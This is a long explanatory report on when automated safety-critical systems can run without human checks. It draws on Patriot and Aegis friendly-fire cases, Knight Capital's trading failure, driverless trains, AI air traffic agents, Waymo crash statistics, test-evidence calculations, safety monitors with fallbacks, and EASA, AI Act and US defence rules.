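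The automatic ground collision avoidance system can only avoid terrain on its map, and it can't help an aircraft that is too slow or too badly damaged to pull up. The Air Force is still extending it, according to *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (U.S. Air Force, 2026).

### Patriot and Aegis

Firing a missile at the wrong aircraft is more dangerous than pulling up unnecessarily, which is almost always safe. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can identify a target and fire at it unless an operator intervenes. It also has a semi-automatic mode, in which it selects targets but an operator has to order the launch.

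During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. The British inquiry found that the software had classified the returning Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The aircraft did not respond to the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a fault. The Patriot battery had no working link to other units, which might have recognised the aircraft. Its crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

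In the second case, Patriot reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how a commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order an attack. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the board blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays, software and operating procedures that did not suit the mission. Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default because a real ballistic missile leaves very little time to respond. Training relied on rote drills, and operators learned to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the incidents, a human confirmed a target that the software had misidentified. Kahn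 and colleagues see this as automation bias, and cite a researcher's remark that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is in effect fully automatic.

With so many friendly aircraft flying, even rare mistakes were dangerous. According to the Board, Patriot faced nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Firing on two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of roughly 1 in 20,000. But if Patriot fired on nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, 2 of its 11 targets were friendly. The Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

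The Navy's Aegis system has very similar automatic functions, including one that fires without human action. Crews can separately switch on automatic identification, friend-or-foe queries and the removal of false radar tracks. Kahn and colleagues describe several trained sailors working to identify a single target, with manuals that warn them about equipment failures.

The crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* made an even worse error in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The system correctly showed a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and expecting an attack. About seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the shooting, far longer than the Patriot crew had.

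These disasters are too few to show that either service's approach is safer. Ships and land batteries face different traffic, and nobody has published how often each crew corrected a wrong identification or overruled a right one. The *Vincennes* case does show that a human decision is not necessarily a check on the system, since the crew replaced a correct output with a wrong one.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

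On 1 August 2012, a software error cost Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained how it happened in a 2013 order.

Knight had written new code for a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, and a change in 2005 had disconnected it from the counter that tracked when an order was complete. In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody reviewed the work.

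When the market opened, orders with the reused setting switched on reached the eighth server. Power Peg began sending small orders and didn't stop, because it no longer had the counter. From 212 customer orders it produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading went wrong, the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there too and made the losses grow faster.

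Knight could easily have stopped the trading by blocking its own orders, without putting lives at risk. But it had no automatic control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in others. It still had to close these positions after the orders stopped.

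The SEC fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. An automatic limit on total exposure could have stopped the program within seconds, without anyone having to work out what Power Peg was doing. Having a person approve every trade would not have been realistic.

### Driverless trains

Urban railways have run trains without drivers since the early 1980s. Copenhagen opened a driverless metro in 2002, and Paris finished converting its oldest metro line to driverless operation in 2012. Software starts, stops and spaces the trains, while staff in a control centre watch the whole line and deal with faults.

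A train can stop and stay where it is. Braking at 1.2 metres per second squared from 80 kilometres an hour, it stops in about 19 seconds and 200 metres. Engineers therefore design the signalling so that a train needs continuous permission to move. If the radio link fails or the software loses track of a train's position, the brakes come on. This may delay passengers, but it gives staff time to investigate.

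The track also removes many decisions. Trains can't swerve or meet unexpected cross traffic, and many driverless lines have fences and platform doors that keep people off the rails. Unlike a robotaxi's software, a train's software doesn't have to predict what a cyclist will do.

These protections can fail. In Osaka in 1993, a driverless train ran through its last stop into a barrier and injured more than 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a train set off in the wrong direction at a terminus, hit the buffers and injured more than a dozen. A wire that carried the direction signal had broken, and the motors kept their previous setting. The designers had not made the train stop if it lost that signal. Stopping isn't always safe, though, since a burning train in a tunnel should usually continue to the next station if it can.

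### Why the results differ

A human has little or no time to check an individual action by these systems, with the partial exception of trains. The systems differ much more in what happens when they are wrong.

| System | Safe stop | How bounded the setting is | How an error spreads | Conflicting orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | None in flight | Nearby aircraft with working transponders | Usually within one encounter | Controller may contradict it; TCAS has priority |
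| Auto GCAS | None, but pulling up usually ends the danger | Mapped terrain | One aircraft | Pilot can override it |
| Patriot | Holding fire, which is dangerous if the threat is real | Open sky with friends and enemies | A launch may kill before anyone corrects it | Operator can halt an engagement |
| Knight's trading program | Blocking new orders | Fixed trading rules, changing markets | Thousands of trades in seconds | Staff tried to repair it while it ran |
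| Driverless metro | Braking, in most cases | Closed track | Mostly one train | Control centre can stop trains |

A safe stop protects people only if something triggers it in time. Knight had one but lost $10 million a minute because staff had to trigger it and did not yet understand the fault. The metro's brakes come on even if nobody has diagnosed the fault. Auto GCAS cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air, but its one manoeuvre almost always gives the pilot more time.

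The conditions a system operates in can change while the system stays the same. A Patriot battery has good reason to fire quickly when a mass missile attack is expected. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries were just as ready to fire, but many allied aircraft were in the sky. The Patriot's record from the 1991 Gulf War was therefore a poor guide to how often it would misidentify friendly aircraft in Iraq.

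Conflicting orders are a separate danger, because two reasonable instructions can together cause a collision. Giving the human the final say is not always safest. At Überlingen, the crew followed the human controller, whose information was older and who did not know what the other aircraft was doing. A fixed rule about which order takes priority can solve this if everyone knows the rule and the human can find out what the machine has ordered.

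Supporters of full autonomy can point out that people added the fatal error in several of these cases. The *Vincennes* crew misread correct data, and Knight's engineers spread the fault to seven more servers. People are also slow. A controller needs several seconds just to speak an instruction, and the one at Überlingen took almost eight.

The opposing argument is that people notice things the designers did not foresee. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more and reported the alert as a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected by clouds. In a Scientific American article, the former British Airways chief pilot John Leahy warns that automation "can actually make things worse", and the pilot and instructor Shem Malmquist says that people who depend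 on it lower their guard. The article's other objections include cyberattacks and emergencies unlike anything in past flight data.

Both arguments rest on selected cases. Investigators study disasters closely, but most human corrections of a machine go unreported. Still, Petrov had a few minutes and a reason for doubt that did not come from the satellites, which made him an independent check in the sense used earlier. His case supports keeping a human in the decision when that person has both time and independent evidence, but it doesn't support requiring human approval for a decision that must be made in two seconds.

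People also still have many responsibilities when nobody checks a system's individual actions. A technician at Knight missed a server, maintenance staff in Zurich did not tell the controller what they had switched off, and the Army chose Patriot's default mode. In all three cases, there was time for a check before the danger began.

### AI in air traffic control in late 2026

No air traffic control service had let AI separate aircraft in normal operations by late 2026. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, January 2026) states that no system in use anywhere automated controllers' decisions. Existing tools predict flight paths and identify conflicts, but controllers decide how to resolve them.

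The largest new project, the US Federal Aviation Administration's SMART system, still only advises the traffic managers who plan routes and schedules across the whole airspace. Controllers continue to keep aircraft apart. The head of the company that built SMART says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that "the machine never makes a decision". The $875 million system launched on 21 September, starting with three airports around Washington, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

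Having authority over a decision does not mean being able to check the advice behind it. The software uses more than 200 data sources to find the best path for every flight in the country, and no manager could reproduce that work by hand. A bad schedule usually causes delays and congestion long before it endangers anyone, so there is more time to correct it than a bad turn. The controllers' union said it had not taken part in the design or testing, and a congressman whose district includes one of the airports objected to using his constituents as "guinea pigs".

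Maastricht's control centre (MUAC), where controllers tried sharing flights with software, plans to go further with ARGOS, which EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes as the centre's next-generation system. MUAC's presentation *ARGOS* set the aim of fully automating separation in simple traffic and supporting controllers in complex traffic. The system was probably still a prototype in July 2026, when EUROCONTROL signed a contract for a programmer, listed in its *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC* (2026). According to Carvell and colleagues, ARGOS's solutions come from hand-written rules of thumb, not from the latest AI techniques.

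The initial requirements for ARGOS include a larger margin for predictions further ahead. Aircraft must be at least 5 miles apart now, and their predicted distance must be at least 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. The pair in the earlier example, with a predicted distance of 5.7 miles in just under eight minutes, would fail this test, so the conflict would have been detected even with the old wind forecast. However, software using these margins will also turn many aircraft that would have passed safely.

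In Britain, Project Bluebird has tested AI agents on simulated air traffic. Its partners are NATS, the country's main air traffic control provider, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the simulation, which reproduces traffic at the London Area Control Centre from historical and live data. Carvell and colleagues gave Hawk and Falcon, the two agents described earlier, an adapted version of the exam that trainee controllers take after a five-month basic course. Each agent handled three half-hour exercises in a fictional sector while an instructor graded it.

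| Was the agent satisfactory in: | Safety? | Controlling? | Planning? | Coordination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A trainee has to be satisfactory in every area to pass. The exam was also easier for the agents in some ways, because they did not have to talk to pilots and the researchers left out the human-factors assessment. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says one agent failed in the first round because it lacked processing power. The team had limited how far ahead the agent planned so that it could respond in real time. Aerospace America reported plans for a 2026 experiment in which an agent would receive live data about real aircraft.

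The agents failed on safety although the assessors' comments record no aircraft coming too close together. Trainee controllers learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, regardless of the wind or how slowly a pilot responds. The aircraft then remain safe for a while if the radio fails or the controller is busy elsewhere. The assessors noted six occasions when Hawk had not ensured this. An agent that keeps aircraft apart only by continually correcting their paths could put them in danger as soon as it stops working, and a controller would then have to take over traffic that the agent had arranged.

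## What evidence a system needs before it runs without a human check

How much evidence a system needs before it runs without a human check depends on what people do with its outputs. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA proposes that a tool may need no qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its task, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without verifying it, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The proposal covers AI tools used by approved organisations, and EASA offered it for discussion, not as a rule. An air traffic agent that fails a trainee's exam isn't ready to work alone, but passing wouldn't be enough either, because the exam's three half-hour exercises would probably miss a fault that appears once a year.

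The principle moves the burden of proof from the operator to the system. Suppose an air traffic service tolerates one uncorrected error in 10,000 predictions. If its controllers correct more of the tool's errors, the service can accept a less accurate tool.

| Errors the controllers correct | Highest tolerable error rate for the tool | Test predictions needed, all of them right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
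| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

To keep the same number of errors from getting through, a tool must be shown to make half as many errors before dropping a human check that caught half of them, and a tenth as many before dropping one that caught 90%. A controller who approves every output without checking belongs in the bottom row, so approval alone shouldn't exempt a tool from qualification. Planting errors and counting how many the controller catches would show which row applies.

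### How much a clean record proves

The last column of the table comes from a standard statistical calculation. If a tool fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* and smaller when *p* is higher, so engineers call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours without a failure. One unit running day and night would need about 3,400 years, and a thousand units would need 3.4 years. Aircraft designers have to meet roughly this rate for failures that regulators class as hazardous, and a rate a hundred times lower for catastrophic failures.

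A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is exactly one failure in 10 million hours, it has only a 5% chance of running for 30 million hours without one. A system with a tenth of that failure rate still fails the test about a quarter of the time. After one failure, the required test time rises to about 47 million hours.

The trials also have to be independent and relevant. In the earlier example, only 100 of the 10,000 pairs of aircraft were heading for a conflict. To show that the tool misses fewer than one conflict in 1,000, the service needs 3,000 conflicts with no misses, which would take 300,000 pairs at the same conflict rate. If one old wind forecast affects every pair in an afternoon, the afternoon counts as something closer to one trial than to hundreds. Similarly, a thousand units running the same software collect hours quickly, but those hours are not fully independent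 because the units share the software's faults.

Software updates weaken the count further because, strictly speaking, each new version starts from zero. If a fleet of a thousand units gets an update every three months, no version runs for more than about 2.2 million hours. Even a perfect record shows only that the version fails less than once in 730,000 hours, which is 14 times short of the target. A developer can carry over old results by showing that an update could not have affected the failures being counted. This is easy for a new colour on the display, but very hard for a retrained model, because retraining can change any of its outputs.

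The count also applies only to the conditions in which the system ran. If storms make up 1% of 30 million hours without a failure, only 300,000 of those hours were in storms. In a storm, the system could still fail as often as once in 100,000 hours.

Simulation can help with both problems. It can produce thousands of conflicts on demand, concentrate on storms, and repeat the same scenarios after every update. But its results are only as reliable as the simulator. If the simulator uses the same wrong wind model as the tool, the tool's predictions will match the simulated outcomes, and both will be wrong. Developers can look for such mistakes by comparing simulated and real outcomes for ordinary events, but they have little real data on the rarest ones.

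### The record of driverless taxis

Robotaxis have the most detailed public safety record of any fully autonomous system that has to react within seconds. Most of it concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed crash comparison that Waymo cites, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

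Waymo's regularly updated *Safety Impact* page extends the comparison to 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The counts in this table are calculated from the page's published percentages.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

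These are the company's own figures, but outsiders can reproduce them, since Waymo publishes its mileage and takes the crashes from reports it must file with the federal government. An outside study also supports them. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers'. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often but were hit from behind only 40% less often, and software has less power to prevent that second kind of crash.

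The result is based on 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Waymo's own page gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco, which doesn't contradict the IIHS figure because the two cover different years and different crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that IIHS's San Francisco figure may be low because of inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable.

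### Which humans to compare with

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. Some of these drivers are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The comparison can show whether replacing average driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but not whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. For that, Waymo would need to know how many miles sober, attentive people drive, and nobody collects that figure. It uses an attentive driver as a benchmark only in simulated collisions. It also has no public data for comparing its cars with human taxi drivers.

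*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study compared Waymo with all human drivers and with a somewhat safer group, people driving the newest cars, which have modern safety aids. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for the safer group. Property damage claims were 88% and 86% lower, respectively. The choice between these two groups makes little difference to the results.

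Human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate when it compares its cars with human drivers. Without this adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates of airbag deployment or serious injury.

A mismatch of units can produce a much larger error. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes. Comparing its crashed cars per mile with human crashes per mile would make a fleet as safe as human drivers look about 1.7 times as dangerous.

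Robotaxis also often drive empty, so there is nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering several companies, estimates how much this makes their crashes look less severe. Someone was injured in 28% of 167 driverless crashes, compared with 66% of human-driven ones. The share was 44% for driverless cars with a passenger. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap, though trips with passengers may also differ in route and speed. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries outside its cars and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Since crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes, empty seats probably explain only a small part of the reduction.

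### Fatal crashes

Road deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles may be too few to show that a fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the human rate as 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for most of the past decade. The number of miles a fleet needs depends on how many fatal crashes it has had.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.34 per 100 million |
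|---|---|
| 0 | 224 million |
| 1 | 354 million |
| 2 | 470 million |
| 3 | 579 million |

Waymo has driven enough miles for a comparison with the national death rate only if none of its cars has been in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. This crash counts because the comparison includes crashes regardless of fault. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough mileage for a statistically significant result on deaths. The calculation is also rough, because the national rate includes freeway driving and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes.

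To get evidence about fatal crashes sooner, Waymo reconstructed real ones from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but past crashes by human drivers can't include mistakes that only software makes. In 2023, for example, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

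Waymo's record has other limits. Waymo had no driverless cars on freeways during the IIHS study, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow. Crash counts also leave out incidents in which cars pass stopped school buses or block emergency vehicles, as Streetsblog USA points out. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because each version has too few on its own. That is reasonable for judging the service's overall record, but it can't show that the newest version is safe. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

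The record also comes from cars that were already on the road. To decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, Waymo relies instead on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The same applies to any new system, because someone has to justify its first hour of operation before it has a record.

### Stating where the system works, and noticing when it is elsewhere

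A safety case starts with the operating domain, the stated conditions in which developers have designed the system to work and shown that it does. The conditions should be ones that the system can detect while it runs. For the conflict tool, part of the domain might look like this:

| Condition | Limit | How the software can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the wind forecast | Two hours | Time stamp |
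| Difference between forecast and measured ground speed | 6 knots | Radar |
| Traffic in the sector | 20 aircraft | Count |
| Aircraft avoiding storms | None on a route the tool doesn't have | Only if controllers enter every new route |

These limits would have caught the tool's 12-knot mistake in the earlier example. The last row is a weakness because it relies on busy controllers. The service could have the software compare each aircraft's heading with its planned route, or it could require a human check whenever storms are nearby.

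In ordinary software, an engineer can trace each output back to a written requirement. A machine-learning model lacks this traceability, and EASA uses the domain as a substitute, according to the blogger's summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. The developer can at least show that an output arose under conditions for which there is evidence. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA gives little guidance on how to define those conditions or translate them into limits for the model itself.

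A broad domain requires many tests. Six conditions with four ranges each make 4,096 combinations, so at 3,000 tests per combination, the developer needs more than 12 million tests. Developers can reduce that number by narrowing the domain or by arguing that the system behaves similarly across some combinations, but they need evidence for that argument.

An input can also satisfy every stated limit and still be unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a flight by an aircraft type with an unusual climb. The model will usually produce a prediction anyway, possibly with high confidence. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that an AI system at the edge of its domain may stop answering, or make up an answer without telling the user.

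Developers can add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs, either by measuring how far each input lies from the training data or by checking whether several separately trained models disagree. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar and the detector catches 95% of them, one prediction in 2,000 still rests on an unfamiliar input that the detector missed. Developers should measure the detection rate on kinds of unfamiliar input that they didn't use to build the detector, because they won't have anticipated the ones that occur in use either.

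### A simple monitor with the power to take over

Engineers can prove less about a complex controller if they pair it with a simple backup. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, called the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Before an action proposed by the complex controller takes effect, a small monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the situation safe afterwards. The action goes ahead if it could, and otherwise the backup takes over. The fighter jets' ground-collision system works in much the same way, with the pilot in place of the complex controller.

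For an air traffic agent, the monitor could apply the rule that the trainees learn. It would let an instruction through only if every aircraft would stay at least 5 miles from the others for the next ten minutes without further instructions. It would check this using the measured speeds and the formula for two crossing aircraft, allowing for errors in speed. Such a program can be short enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it follows its rule, although they can't prove that the radar is right or that pilots will follow instructions.

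Adding a monitor that can stop the agent's unsafe instructions greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose the agent proposes an unsafe instruction less than once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, an unsafe instruction gets through less than once in 10 million hours. Showing the agent's rate takes 30,000 hours without an unsafe proposal, which a hundred units can run in under two weeks. Showing the monitor's rate takes 3,000 unsafe proposals, all of which the monitor stops, and a simulator can generate those. Showing the same level of safety for the agent alone would take 30 million hours. But if the agent and the monitor use the same bad data, their errors are related and the two rates can't be multiplied.

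A monitor also needs a hazard that it can detect with a simple rule, such as too little distance between aircraft. A car's monitor would first have to classify the shape ahead as a person or a plastic bag, which takes a complex model of its own.

### The fallback

The fallback, which keeps the operation safe once the monitor steps in or the system leaves its domain, can become the main danger if the system uses it too often. Suppose it creates a dangerous situation once in every 1,000 uses. If the monitor triggers it once in 10,000 hours, the fallback alone causes one dangerous situation in 10 million hours. If false alarms trigger it once in 100 hours, it causes one in 100,000 hours. The Cruise accident shows that a fallback can be dangerous, because the car was pulling over, a manoeuvre designers choose to make a stopped car safer.

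If the fallback is a human, the developer has to show that this person can take over without having followed the situation beforehand. For air traffic, that means stopping the agent without warning at busy moments in a simulator and seeing whether controllers keep all 20 aircraft apart. If they need four minutes to understand the traffic, the agent has to keep every aircraft on a path that will stay safe for longer than that after it stops.

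Tests should also cover many failures at once, because a fallback that works well for one car may not work for hundreds. Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff in confusing situations, and an outside auditor has reviewed this arrangement. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across the city, and so many cars requested confirmation at the same time that some blocked traffic while they waited.

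### Release in stages, and what to watch afterwards

Developers can limit the harm from undetected faults by releasing a system gradually. The conflict tool might begin in "shadow" operation, where it computes turns but sends none, while controllers work as usual. Its developers can compare its choices with the controllers' and investigate the differences. This comparison can't show how the tool's own turns would have worked out, because the traffic follows the controllers' instructions. The service could next let the tool act in one quiet sector with a long veto period, then without a veto, and only later in busier traffic. Waymo also expanded gradually, opening its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

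Waiting for proof also has a downside. Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers, and nobody can be sure of that early on. Releasing them in small stages limits the harm if they are not.

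After release, failures are too rare to serve as a warning. A fleet of a thousand units runs 24,000 hours a day, so at one failure per 10 million hours it has one about every 14 months. If an update makes the system ten times worse, the first failure will still take about six weeks on average. Interventions by the monitor are much more frequent. If they normally happen once per 1,000 hours, the fleet has 24 a day, and a tenfold rise to 240 would be obvious within the first day. The service should decide before release how large a rise will lead it to stop the system, because it will be under pressure to keep it running later.

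Public monitoring of robotaxis is much cruder. Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, and the IIHS researchers had to read the crash reports by hand, which Teoh and colleagues call unsustainable. Jang had a language model read them instead, but in 46% of the crashes where the report form named a police agency, the model predicted that nobody would have called the police, because the company's written account never mentioned them.

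### What the law requires and what regulators have proposed

In aviation, most of these requirements are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains what EASA calls detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The notice covers Levels 1 and 2, where a human still decides or oversees, and only some kinds of machine learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

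Under the proposal, organisations would have to define an operating domain for each system and show that their training and test data represent it. They would also have to assess the risks before applying for approval, set measurable performance indicators, and detect deviations in service. Halldale quotes EASA as saying that a system would not be allowed to keep learning in operation, and that the agency would at first limit how critical an AI's function may be. Updates would have to go through a controlled, documented process, which partly addresses the problem of counting hours across versions. The European Cockpit Association thinks the rules should go further and leave all decisions to humans.

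These specifications will bind an air traffic service only once they are connected to the rules it already follows. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect them. The proposal's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations EASA intends to amend, including those on air traffic management and controllers' licences.

The proposed Issue 03 of EASA's guidance, which adds Level 3, isn't binding either. If the blogger's summary is right, developers could use experience from shadow operations as evidence. They could also get a "net safety benefit" if a system clearly makes operations safer overall, which would lower the required level of assurance by one step, except for the most catastrophic failures. The idea makes sense, because a rule based only on the harm a system might cause can keep a life-saving one out of service. But a new system rarely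 has good evidence of its benefit. Waymo needed tens of millions of miles to collect such evidence, with a service already running.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require anyone to check each output, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In that case, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities.

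The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as safety components of power grids and road traffic. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aviation, but under the Act the EU must take such requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA's "delegated oversight", in which software monitors the AI, is meant to satisfy Article 14, but it may not, because the article refers to oversight by natural persons.

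Military systems are outside the AI Act. In the United States, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve each shot. Developers must test an autonomous weapon under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and retest it after changes to make sure that safety features still work. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks must still be tested but are exempt from the review. This exemption probably covers much of what Patriot and Aegis do.

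| Text | Status in October 2026 | Role of humans | Evidence before use | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Decide or oversee | Risk assessment, operating domain, representative data | Monitoring, controlled updates |
| EASA's proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Remote or absent at Level 3 | Scaled to risk, with possible credit for shadow operation | Continuing risk assessment |
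| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Able to understand, override and stop | Left to other articles | People able to detect anomalies |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the US Defense Department | "Appropriate" judgment over force | Realistic tests, senior review for most weapons | Retesting after changes |

Neither Article 14 nor the directive sets a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of test hours, so whoever approves a system under them must choose and defend those figures.
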